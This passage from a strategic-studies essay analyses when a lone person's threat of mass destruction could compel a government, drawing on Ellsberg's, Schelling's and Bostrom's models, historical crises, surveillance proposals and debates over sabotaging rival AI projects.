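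A 2025 forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, applies this reasoning to weapons that advanced AI might invent. The post argues that spending on defence has to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while an attacker can put everything into whatever the defenders have neglected. A society might be almost immune to ordinary pandemics and still be helpless against some other weapon. The post accepts that defence has the advantage in some fields, such as cryptography, but a single cheap weapon with no countermeasure would defeat a strategy that relied on defence alone.

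The post is partly a reply to people who favour broad defensive preparation. Supporters of "d/acc" want to develop defensive technology faster and spread it widely. Helen Toner has proposed "adaptation buffers", and Luke Drago and Rudolf L have proposed "defensive augmentation", both of which involve preparing society by distributing technology widely before the worst dangers arrive. Bostrom also sees value in outbreak monitoring, stronger public health systems and better air filters, but warns that these cover only some dangers and may protect people only temporarily.

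In another forum thread, *Consequences of increased ability to kill*, one participant objected more generally to pessimism about defence, arguing that anyone who has a future weapon will live among people with similar technology. If one person could steer an asteroid towards Earth, a company or government could steer it away. The participant compared the fear of all-powerful individuals to the claim that Spartacus could have conquered Rome if he had used a tank. Another participant answered that the invention of nuclear weapons had not brought any way to stop them, and that states rely on the threat of retaliation instead. A third asked whether anyone could measure the balance between attack and defence, perhaps by comparing the skilled hours needed to create a pathogen with those needed to design a vaccine, but nobody offered a figure.

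The Spartacus objection works well if the person merely got a new technology first, but less well if nobody else can match the person's own abilities. Even then, others could study the weapon after seeing it used, so the advantage might shrink.

Defence also helps more against coercion than against an attacker who simply wants to kill. Suppose a government thinks refusing a demand carries a 40 percent risk that a city will be destroyed, and that giving in would be a tenth as bad as losing the city. If it trusts the threatener to spare a city that complies, it should surrender, because the risk is above 10 percent. A defence that stops three attacks out of four cuts the risk to 10 percent, and shelters or medicines that halve the harm raise the threshold for surrender to 20 percent. The government should then refuse, even though the city is still far from safe. But if the threatener can attack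 four times, this defence has about a 68 percent chance of failing at least once. An imperfect defence is therefore most useful if it gives the authorities time to find the person before the next attack.

### Threatening the threatener

Governments usually discourage killing by threatening to punish it. Bostrom argues that such threats cannot protect a world in which mass destruction is easy, because they would not deter the few people willing to destroy civilisation at great cost to themselves, even if the authorities were certain to catch them. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". The participants in *Consequences of increased ability to kill* raised the same problem about anyone whose only goal is to kill as many people as possible.

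A person who hopes to rule, by contrast, usually wants to stay alive and have something left to rule, so the government has something to threaten. But the punishment would be hard to carry out. States deter one another partly because each has cities and armies that the other can hit, while a single person in hiding has no territory to attack. The government could threaten the person's family or friends, but a democracy would probably have to break its own laws to do so, and the threat would mean little to someone who cared about nobody.

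Deterrence also weakens once the threatener has carried out an attack. Someone who has already killed a million people can expect the harshest available punishment, so the threat of punishment would do little to stop them from killing a million more. The government might have to offer to spare the person's life or allow them to go into exile if they stop. Citizens would hate that bargain, but without it the threatener would lose nothing by continuing.

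Taking office would give the person making the threat more to lose, because foreign states could isolate or attack a ruler's residence, wealth and government. But most of the people killed in a foreign attack would be the ruler's subjects, who were already the ruler's hostages. Foreign governments might therefore have more success offering help to anyone inside the country willing to arrest the ruler.

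### One holder, two holders and many

Someone threatening mass destruction has the best chance of ruling if nobody else has the same power, but such a monopoly might not last. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its own, but Bostrom thinks it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. To remain the only holder, a person would have to watch every laboratory that might repeat the discovery, which would take a large organisation or a machine that did the same work.

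If there are two holders and both have weapons that would survive an attack, each has reason to leave the other alone. Otherwise, they are in what Bostrom calls a "safe first strike" world, where whoever attacks first can destroy the other and come through relatively unharmed. Fear alone could then start a war between holders who both prefer peace. This danger might be especially great between two individuals, because killing one person is much easier than destroying a superpower's arsenal.

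A government facing threats from two rivals would have less reason to surrender to either. If both demanded the presidency, giving it to one might lead the other to destroy the city. That possibility would raise the critical risk, even if the first rival kept every promise. The rivalry would also put the city in more danger. If the second person sided with the government instead, the first might hold back, but the government would then depend on its protector's goodwill.

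The chance that someone uses the weapon grows with the number of holders, and it can become high with far fewer than the billions of holders Huemer imagined. If each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of using the weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with ten holders, 63 percent with a hundred and over 99 percent with five hundred. These figures are only a guide, because real holders would influence one another. Mutual fear might restrain them, but one attack might also provoke or inspire others.

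How bad this would be depends on what each weapon can do. Bostrom compares two worlds in which a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to make a weapon. Most cities might survive if the weapon is a small nuclear device, but civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if it is a disease that could kill billions from a single release. *Consequences of increased ability to kill* suggests that a world where many people hold such power has only two stable conditions, in which either everybody dies or everyone with the power takes care never to use force first. The second condition would rule out dictatorship by threat, because any subject could answer a threat with another, but it would require restraint even from people whom no threat can deter.

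### Monopoly or dispersed threats

The forum post on offence-dominant weapons concludes that somebody has to monopolise them, because mutual deterrence breaks down as the number of actors increases. A central authority must therefore stop others from acquiring the weapons while it still has a lead. The author expects the United States and China to nationalise the first laboratories to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and then restrict everyone else. Ordinary people could still use AI, but only systems that refused to help make weapons.

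The author thinks most people might live well even if a handful of politicians or executives held all the power. AI could make goods so abundant that supporting everyone would take only a small fraction of the rulers' wealth, and at least a few rulers would probably want to do it. Those few could deter the others from harming the rest of humanity by threatening to use their own weapons, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter an American attack.

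A reply to the post reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that the powerful also have an urge to dominate others, which is often stronger than their altruism, so a world that depended on their kindness would be full of abuse. It cited North Korea as a warning, because the government there can threaten foreign powers while its citizens have no comparable threat to use against it. On this view, firearms brought ordinary people into politics because they allowed a peasant to shoot a knight. The reply argued that people's "threat-value" protects them from exploitation, and that cheap weapons that favour the attacker help them keep it. The author welcomed the possibility that a few people might one day be able to harm the strongest powers, but thought they would never be able to defeat them.

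The history of firearms gives this argument only limited support. China had gunpowder by the ninth century and remained a monarchy for about another thousand years. The growing economic value of ordinary workers may explain the spread of democracy at least as well, although the reply rejected that explanation because slaves are valuable too.

A citizen with a rifle can threaten a ruler without endangering the whole city. A plague or a nuclear bomb would also kill thousands or millions of other people, and its owner could use it against neighbours as easily as against a tyrant. If ordinary people need the power to threaten the strong, weapons that can single out a ruler would protect them at much lower risk than weapons of mass destruction. The forum post is more persuasive about the danger of spreading weapons of mass destruction, while the reply is more persuasive about the danger of trusting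 whoever monopolises them.

### Surveillance as a remedy

Governments might instead try to stop anyone from getting the power. Huemer proposes closely monitoring everyone, especially government officials, so that others could step in as soon as somebody started trying to destroy the world. The argument for dictatorship by threat implies that a person with superhuman destructive power will become a tyrant, but Huemer's argument implies that fear of such people will make states tyrannical before any of them has made a demand.

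Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each could destroy a city, states would need what he calls preventive policing to intercept almost anyone who began to prepare an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software reviews the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

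A dangerous discovery could spread within hours, but a surveillance system would take years to build, so states might build one in advance and leave most of it switched off. Every country would have to take part, because a disease released in one could kill people everywhere. Bostrom therefore thinks some dangers would call for strong global governance as well, which a single dominant superpower could in principle provide. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

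Bostrom presents this as what safety might require, but leaves open whether the added safety would justify the drawbacks. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." In the paper, he warns that better social control could help despots survive rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it took the place of a more reckless one begun in a crisis.

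One of Huemer's readers objected that the state has historically been the best tool for small groups that wanted to destroy whole peoples, and doubted that governments would manage such risks better than free markets. Huemer accepted the point about states but replied that it doesn't show how to deal with dangerous individuals. Another reader denied that losing privacy amounts to tyranny, since hunter-gatherers had none. But members of a small band can all watch one another, whereas modern surveillance lets a few people watch everyone.

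*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions the need for such a system, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If making the weapon takes years of skilled work, few people are likely to have both the wish and the ability, but if it is easy enough to make, a few willing people are enough. Intrusive policing could also make more people hate the society that imposed it.

Someone who wants to rule might find the surveillance system more useful than the weapon it was built to stop, because it would let them use force against particular people, and they might not need to threaten a city.

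### Sabotage between AI powers

States may also try to disarm a rival before its power is complete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this to happen with advanced AI. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This threat is meant to keep states from trying, much as the fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another.

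The proposal responds to a fear that one side will gain what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. To gain this advantage, it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts worry AI could locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

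If Fearon is right, a country that loses the AI race could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead assumes that the winner would dominate in every domain and leave the loser with no credible second strike. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of being disarmed could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage is feasible because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have weak security and depend on fragile supply chains for their chips. States would escalate in steps, concentrating on "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens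 punishment after an attack, this scheme would disable the dangerous project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Arnold's main criticism is that states can't see one another's progress well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. States would have to watch many laboratories, a breakthrough might come too fast for them to respond, and spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its work. If each side knows that the other may attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without their proposal. They also say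 that in most projections recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. In Ellsberg's terms, *c* is then about equal to *d* and the critical risk is close to 100 percent, so the state might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its programme, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

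In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think that recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

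Other proposals try to reduce the fear that would lead states to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and assurance along with resilience. A state that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to bomb the rival's data centres.

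Foreign states could also sabotage an advanced AI system controlled by one person, because large data centres are easier to find than a person in hiding. Sabotage would be harder if the system could run on little hardware, or if its owner had already spread copies of it. Foreign states would also need to see the system as a danger to themselves. They would have much less reason to risk a war over a ruler who used AI only to control people at home.

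## What makes a threat of mass destruction believable

Premise 3 is that the target believes the threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses. The government in the original example has watched an island disappear at the announced hour, so it knows the person can destroy its largest city, but it still has to judge whether the person would do it.

### How much belief is enough

Suppose ministers would accept up to 50,000 deaths to avoid handing over the country, as they might in a war against an invader, and the threatened city has a million inhabitants. Then *c* = 50,000, *d* = 1,000,000, and the critical risk is 5 percent. If *p*, the chance of punishment, is 4 percent, refusing leads to *pd* = 40,000 expected deaths, so the government should refuse. At 6 percent, the figure is 60,000 and the government should give in, provided that surrender brings safety.

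The critical risk shrinks as the threat grows:

| People threatened | Critical risk if surrender is as bad as 50,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 percent |
| 10 million | 0.5 percent |
| 100 million | 0.05 percent |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 160,000 |

This seems to favour the threatener greatly. Ministers could justify refusing someone who threatens all of humanity only if they were more than 99.999 percent sure that the person would not carry out the threat, and nobody can be that sure about a stranger.

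But the same reasoning would oblige the government to obey anyone whose threat it could not completely rule out, including a hoaxer. It also assumes that *p* does not depend on *d*. If the threatener multiplies the threatened deaths by ten and ministers become ten times less inclined to believe the threat, *pd* stays the same and the threatener gains nothing. Each side can only guess at the other's losses and intentions, which is why Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art and not a branch of logic.

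### After the target refuses

In Ellsberg's game, as in the similar model in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the threatener moves last, and after a refusal the threat has already failed. Destroying the city will not reverse the refusal, and the threatener will lose something by doing it, at least the city itself. A promise differs from a threat because its maker has to give something up when it works, rather than when it fails.

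A threatener who cared only about future consequences would therefore not carry out the threat after a refusal. If the government knew this, it would set *p* at zero, and the threat would fail even if the critical risk were only 1 in 160,000.

Nuclear strategists have long faced the same problem with retaliation. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its introduction to an interview about Ellsberg's later work on nuclear war, reports his view that it would make little difference whether the United States or Russia retaliated against an all-out attack by the other. Smoke from the first attack would cool the climate enough to starve most people in the attacking country within a year, so retaliation would only kill them slightly sooner.

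Zagare (2023) argues that classical deterrence theory is inconsistent, and with Marc Kilgour he has built an alternative in which the players are always rational. In their theory, a threat is credible only if the threatener would prefer to carry it out when the moment came. Some wars then cannot be prevented, and Zagare considers leaders who like taking risks the most dangerous.

The person in the example could have a rational motive to punish a refusal, because there are other cities and governments left to threaten. Suppose that ruling the country is worth 100 units to the threatener and that destroying the city is a loss of 10. Destroying it is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of an eventual surrender by more than 10 percentage points. Ministers who work this out have good reason to take the threat seriously.

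That motive disappears as the threatened harm approaches total destruction. Destroying one city out of thirty can frighten the other twenty-nine into obeying, but nobody would be left to obey if the person destroyed humanity. The threat to destroy humanity, which has the lowest critical risk, is therefore also the hardest to defend as a rational plan.

### Binding, forfeits and doubt

In the 1959 lecture, Ellsberg listed four ways threateners can make a punishment plausible when carrying it out would also hurt them. They can bind themselves irrevocably, stake something they would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, including by actually being irrational.

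Binding oneself means giving up the chance to back down. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of troops who burn the bridge behind them. An enemy who expected them to run now has to expect a fight. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine for this reason, and when he attacked a hill, he left its defenders a way to escape. If both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other with the last chance to prevent it. Gandhi's followers could stop a train by lying on the track until only the driver could prevent their deaths.

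A person who can destroy cities at will cannot easily commit irrevocably to carrying out a threat, because they could still choose not to act. If the power lies in their own body, they have no way to give up that choice. The owner of a separate weapon could set it to fire at the deadline and throw away the means of stopping it, but the government would have to take that on trust, and any sensible owner would want to keep a way of stopping it in case ministers surrendered in the last hour. Schelling expected Soviet leaders to be just as suspicious of an American commitment, and to assume that the United States would reconsider and give them what his children called "one more chance."

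Governments can also make it impossible for themselves to back down. If ministers dispersed their powers among the provinces and went into hiding before the deadline, there might be nobody left who could hand over the country. Only the threatener could then save the city.

A forfeit is something the threatener would lose by backing down, such as money, an alliance or a reputation. A president who makes a threat on television risks losing the respect of voters and allies. The person in the example has no party or army to disappoint, and mainly risks not being believed the next time. That person would have more to lose after taking office, because a ruler who lets one act of open defiance pass may soon face hundreds. People could therefore reasonably take a ruler's threats more seriously than an outsider's.

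The government may also be unable to tell what would be rational for the threatener. If ministers think that nine out of ten people in this position would back down and the tenth would prefer to destroy the city, *p* is 10 percent, twice the critical risk in the example. The political scientist Wagner gives a similar account of Cold War plans to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. In his models, the plans only have to convince a state's adversary that the chance of an attack as a last resort is greater than zero, even if they do not give the state the confidence to attack.

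Doubt about a government's restraint can make even an extreme threat somewhat believable. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Schelling points out that this contradicted Kennedy's own policy of keeping responses in proportion, but he found the threat not entirely incredible because no government can guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance.

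A lone threatener has an advantage over a rival state because a government would know far less about a stranger with unprecedented powers, and so would find it harder to tell whether the threat was a bluff. That advantage would shrink once investigators identified the person and could question relatives, colleagues and former friends. Evidence that the person had been kind, for example, might make the threat less believable.

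### Feigned and real madness

The chemist in Conrad's novel, whose explosive jacket kept the police away, said that his safety depended on "character alone". Schelling had heard of patients in mental institutions who got their way by making clear that they might cut their veins or set fire to their clothes. He also described a 1959 meeting at which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to Berlin, and Khrushchev's colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling doubted that the American government could rely on such performances, since it had to appear responsible in everything else it did, but he thought an individual such as the chemist might succeed with them.

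The best-known attempt to feign madness, by Richard Nixon, failed. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) recounts that Nixon told his chief of staff he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. He called this the "Madman theory". In October 1969, eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned away at the last minute and circled nearby. Nixon also instructed Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control.

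The North Vietnamese were not persuaded. Nguyen Co Thach, an aide to their chief negotiator, later explained that Nixon was gradually withdrawing American troops, so "the stick becomes smaller and smaller." The North Vietnamese saw Nixon as a calculating man trying to manipulate them, and this hardened their opposition. Pauly and McDermott add that Nixon drank heavily and probably had less control over himself than either he or the North Vietnamese believed.

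The person in the example would have a similar problem. Someone who announces an explosion in advance, keeps to the timetable and sets a deadline of exactly a week seems sane and careful. It would be hard to persuade ministers that the same person might destroy a city in a rage.

Real anger can make a threat more believable. Pauly and McDermott argue that the desire for revenge is strong and common enough to make even pointless retaliation believable. Anger also makes people take more risks and expect to win, while fear makes them more cautious. Diplomats sometimes invoke anger to strengthen a warning. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet ambassador warned Kissinger that leaders in Moscow were so angry that they wanted to send troops. In 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister that the American people would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological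 weapons.

One person's anger may be more dangerous than a government's, because no cabinet or general staff has to agree before the person acts. A failed raid or an insulting reply might make the person angry enough to carry out the threat even with nothing to gain. Ministers would have to plan for this even if they thought the person was sane.

A reputation for madness has drawbacks, though. People may doubt that a madman will spare them if they obey. The target can also appear irrational, and a threat cannot work on someone who doesn't understand it. Schelling recalls British and American diplomats trying to explain to Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, what would happen to his country if he stayed obstinate. Mossadegh wore pajamas and, by some reports, wept, and the diplomats could not tell whether he understood them.

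### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster rather than certain disaster. He imagined two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other over, because both would fall. But one can move closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel, and the other may give in before somebody slips. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and strategists call the contest brinkmanship.

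Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. Resolve rises with the value of winning and with what the state would lose by yielding, and falls as the possible catastrophe grows. In the simple model, the target's resolve equals its critical risk, *c*/*d*. States may raise the risk very reluctantly, but each hopes the other will find it intolerable first. If both knew whose resolve was greater, the less resolved state would yield at once or never start a crisis, so brinkmanship happens only when they are unsure.

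Suppose the threatener could create a 1 percent chance each day that the city will be destroyed, and would stop as soon as the government surrendered. The risk reaches about 4 percent after four days and 10 percent after ten. A government with a critical risk of 5 percent should hold out if it expects the threatener to give up within four days, and should surrender at once if it expects the pressure to last for ten. This threat is much easier to believe than a threat to destroy the city deliberately, because the threatener only has to let one more day pass.

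The method is dangerous because the risk has to be real. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, notes that many members of Kennedy's advisory group had put the chance of nuclear war at around one in three. He thought it irresponsible to press on while expecting such odds, even given what they believed was at stake. A threatener who ran a 10 percent risk in each of seven confrontations would have about an even chance of causing an unintended disaster.

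Pauly and McDermott raise a different objection, that an accident between nuclear powers does not start a nuclear war by itself. A leader still has to decide how to respond, and fighting is no more rational after the accident than before. They argue that the danger comes from leaders, who may overreact to an accident or lose control of themselves or their subordinates. A single person with a random trigger would avoid part of this problem, because the accident would itself be the punishment. But if that person had complete command of a power inside their own body, there would be no machinery that could malfunction or officers who could disobey. The person could still lose their temper, or claim to have let chance decide, but ministers couldn't check that claim.

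### The doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of binding, a device that could end all human life. It would be buried out of reach and connected to a computer that would set it off if a certain number of nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Nobody would have to choose a pointless retaliation, so an enemy could not hope that the United States would lose its nerve. Kahn rejected the idea because any failure would kill too many people too automatically. According to Pauly and McDermott, Russia has come closest to building such an automatic retaliation system.

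In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling considers using such a threat to enforce any rules at all. If the United States could make the Soviet Union believe that the smallest infringement would bring general war, it could publish whatever code of conduct it liked. He adds that Soviet leaders would have to understand the consequences perfectly and be in control of themselves.

A would-be dictator could not count on either condition in a country of millions. The machine would have to distinguish disobedience from delay, misunderstanding or a broken communications line, and one official who wanted to die, or who hated the government enough, could set it off deliberately. The ruler could keep a way to cancel the punishment, but people would then expect the ruler to use it. The machine would deter people only if they knew about it, and describing it in enough detail to convince them would give engineers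 a chance to look for a way to disable it.

The machine is also better suited to deterrence than to compellence. An explosion on a country's territory is a fairly clear event for a sensor to detect, but a transfer of power takes weeks and involves thousands of acts, any of which the two sides might describe differently.

### What one person would lose by acting

An ordinary terrorist who destroys a city can expect death or life in prison, and a national leader who does so can expect retaliation against the whole country. Someone nobody can hurt or capture would face neither, so their threat to destroy a city would be more believable.

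Invulnerability has a large effect on resolve if the threatener reasons as Powell's states do. Let *g* be what the threatener would gain by winning and *e* what the threatener would lose in the disaster. Running a risk *r* of disaster is worthwhile as long as (1 − *r*)*g* is greater than *re*, so the threatener's resolve, the highest risk worth running, is *g*/(*g* + *e*). If ruling is worth 100, a vulnerable person who would lose 900 in the disaster should accept a risk of up to 10 percent. An invulnerable person who would lose only the city, worth 25, should accept up to 80 percent. Indifference to other people's deaths also raises resolve, because it removes guilt and horror from *e*.

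These figures measure how much risk someone would run while there was still something to win. They do not explain why the threatener would destroy the city after a final refusal. If *e* is zero, the threatener has no reason to hold back, but also has no reason to go ahead unless a later target is watching or the threatener is acting out of anger.

A would-be dictator also can't make *e* zero, because the threatened city is part of what they want to rule. Ellsberg describes a related difficulty in North Vietnam, which had so few valuable targets that American bombers might destroy the "hostages" too soon and leave nothing to threaten. A would-be dictator who threatened twenty cities could destroy one and still have nineteen to rule, but would have to be very angry or uninterested in ruling to destroy all twenty.

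The threatener could aim instead at something the government values more than the threatener does, such as a historic town with little industry. The threatener would lose less by destroying it, which makes the threat more believable, but *d* would also be lower. If the town has 100,000 inhabitants and surrender is still as bad as 50,000 deaths, the critical risk rises from 5 percent to 50 percent.

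### What a demonstration proves

The chance of punishment, *p*, is the chance that the weapon works multiplied by the chance that its owner would use it if it worked. Before the island disappears, ministers might put these at 5 percent and 20 percent, which makes *p* 1 percent. That is below the critical risk of 5 percent, so they ignore the message. Afterwards they are almost certain that the weapon works, *p* rises to nearly 20 percent, and they should seriously consider surrender. A harmless demonstration can therefore be decisive even though it gives no evidence of the person's willingness to kill.

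If ministers think there is only a 2 percent chance that the person would kill a million people, destroying any number of empty islands will not change their minds, because someone who would never hurt anyone could destroy an island as readily as a murderer could. A demonstration can also go wrong. Ellsberg recalls that the first American bombing missions over North Vietnam, in February 1965, did so little damage that Robert McNamara had the estimates deleted from public reports.

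Attacking an inhabited place would reveal more. Suppose that everyone willing to destroy a city would first destroy a village, and so would 10 percent of people unwilling to destroy a city. If a village is destroyed, the probability that this person is willing to destroy a city rises from 2 percent to about 17 percent, well above the critical risk. But the attack may also change how ministers and citizens feel about surrender. If they now consider submitting to this person as bad as 200,000 deaths, the critical risk has risen to 20 percent, and the government should still refuse.

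People who have suffered a shocking loss may become more willing to suffer another. In 1576, unpaid Spanish soldiers sacked Antwerp, and the divided provinces of the Low Countries united against Spain. After an explosion destroyed the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour in 1898, an angry Congress chose a war that two presidents had tried to avoid. Neither event was a planned demonstration, since the soldiers at Antwerp were mutinying and Spain had made no threat against the *Maine*.

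The American bombing of North Vietnam is a closer comparison, because officials intended it partly as a message. Schelling had admired the air strikes of August 1964, which followed reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, as an "expressive bit of repartee." Ellsberg, who worked on both Cuba and Vietnam, thought writers like Schelling greatly exaggerated how clearly governments could send or read signals. He used his earlier model to explain why the bombing failed. Hanoi's critical risk was high because the demand concerned a struggle its leaders considered vital, while Khrushchev could remove his missiles from Cuba without endangering his regime. Hanoi perceived little risk because its leaders understood American politics. Lyndon Johnson had just won a huge majority by campaigning against an opponent who wanted to bomb, and his divided administration never said exactly what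 it was demanding.

One person could avoid some of these mistakes, because they would have no voters to reassure or advisers to satisfy and could state one demand and one deadline. But handing over the state is at least as large a concession as the one Washington demanded of Hanoi, so the critical risk would start high. Warning people to evacuate before the demonstration would limit public anger, but it would also leave ministers unsure whether the person would ever attack a city with people in it.

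## Why a society might refuse even a believable threat

Premise 4 is that the target believes the threatener will spare it if it complies. The ministers in the original example may be sure that the weapon works and think its owner is quite likely to use it, but they still have to work out what they would gain by surrendering.

If Ellsberg's model includes *q*, the chance of destruction after compliance, the government should comply only when (*p* − *q*)*d* is greater than *c*. In the example where surrender is as bad as 50,000 deaths and the city has a million inhabitants, a *q* of 4 percent raises the *p* needed to justify compliance from 5 percent to 9 percent.

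A more destructive weapon lowers both thresholds, but the threshold for ministers who doubt the promise never falls below 4 percent:

| People threatened | *p* needed if surrender brings safety | *p* needed if *q* is 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 million | 0.5 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 100 million | 0.05 percent | 4.05 percent |
| 8 billion | 0.0006 percent | 4.0006 percent |

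The threat gives ministers a reason to surrender equal to the damage an attack would do multiplied by how much they think surrender would reduce the chance of one. If they think an attack is as likely after surrender as after refusal, no weapon is large enough to make surrender worthwhile.

Unlike a kidnapper, who has to keep a promise for a few hours, a ruler has to keep one for years. If the ministers think there is a 1 percent chance each year that the new ruler will destroy the city, the chance over twenty years is about 18 percent, and *p* must be above 23 percent. They should count the danger of refusing over the same twenty years. But if they refuse, the police can keep hunting the threatener and may end that danger early, whereas after a surrender the police would be working for the threatener.

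### Why powerful threateners are hard to trust

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that threateners face an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe that the threatener will hold back if people comply. Someone could prove that they won't use a weapon by destroying it, but they could then no longer threaten anyone with it.

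Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* examines twenty-one attempts to make states give up nuclear weapons programmes by threatening sanctions or force. Fifteen won at least some concession. In the four cases Pauly studied closely (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), governments tended to give way when they became more confident that doing so would bring relief, and greater fear alone was often not enough. Iraq at first destroyed its weapons programmes under American pressure, but during the 1990s its leaders decided that compliance would never end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and Iraq stopped making concessions. Iran is a partial exception, because it cut back its programme after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 without any promise of safety, though it moved some of the work underground.

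Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his weapons programme in 2003 after months of American and British reassurance. Eight years later, American and British air power helped overthrow him.

Victims of ordinary blackmail may also refuse a believable threat if they doubt that giving in will help. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used a virus called WannaCry to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. The threat was believable because the files were already locked, but victims had little reason to think that paying would unlock them. After a week, only about 300 had paid.

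Cebul and colleagues tested the effect of power in a survey experiment in March 2018. They had 1,028 Americans read a story set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers, and threatens to put pressure on nearby American forces if the United States refuses. The story varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable and its promise less believable. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, and on balance respondents were less willing to resist. When China had kept the agreement, they found its promise more believable and its threat no less so, and were about 13 percent less willing to resist.

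This seems to favour a powerful threatener, but the median respondent thought China had an even chance of carrying out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat more frightening. Cebul and colleagues suggest that if people already believe a threat, extra power may add little to it while still making the promise harder to believe. The respondents were also deciding about a few distant islands. Ministers deciding whether to hand over their own country would lose far more if the threatener broke the promise.

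Violence can make the promise even harder to believe. According to Cebul and colleagues, the political scientist Max Abrahms argues that people infer extreme aims from extreme methods, and so doubt that terrorists would stop if they got what they asked for. In the earlier example, destroying a village raised the ministers' estimate of *p* from 2 percent to about 17 percent. If it also raised *q* from zero to 13 percent, the difference between *p* and *q* would be only 4 points, and the ministers should still refuse.

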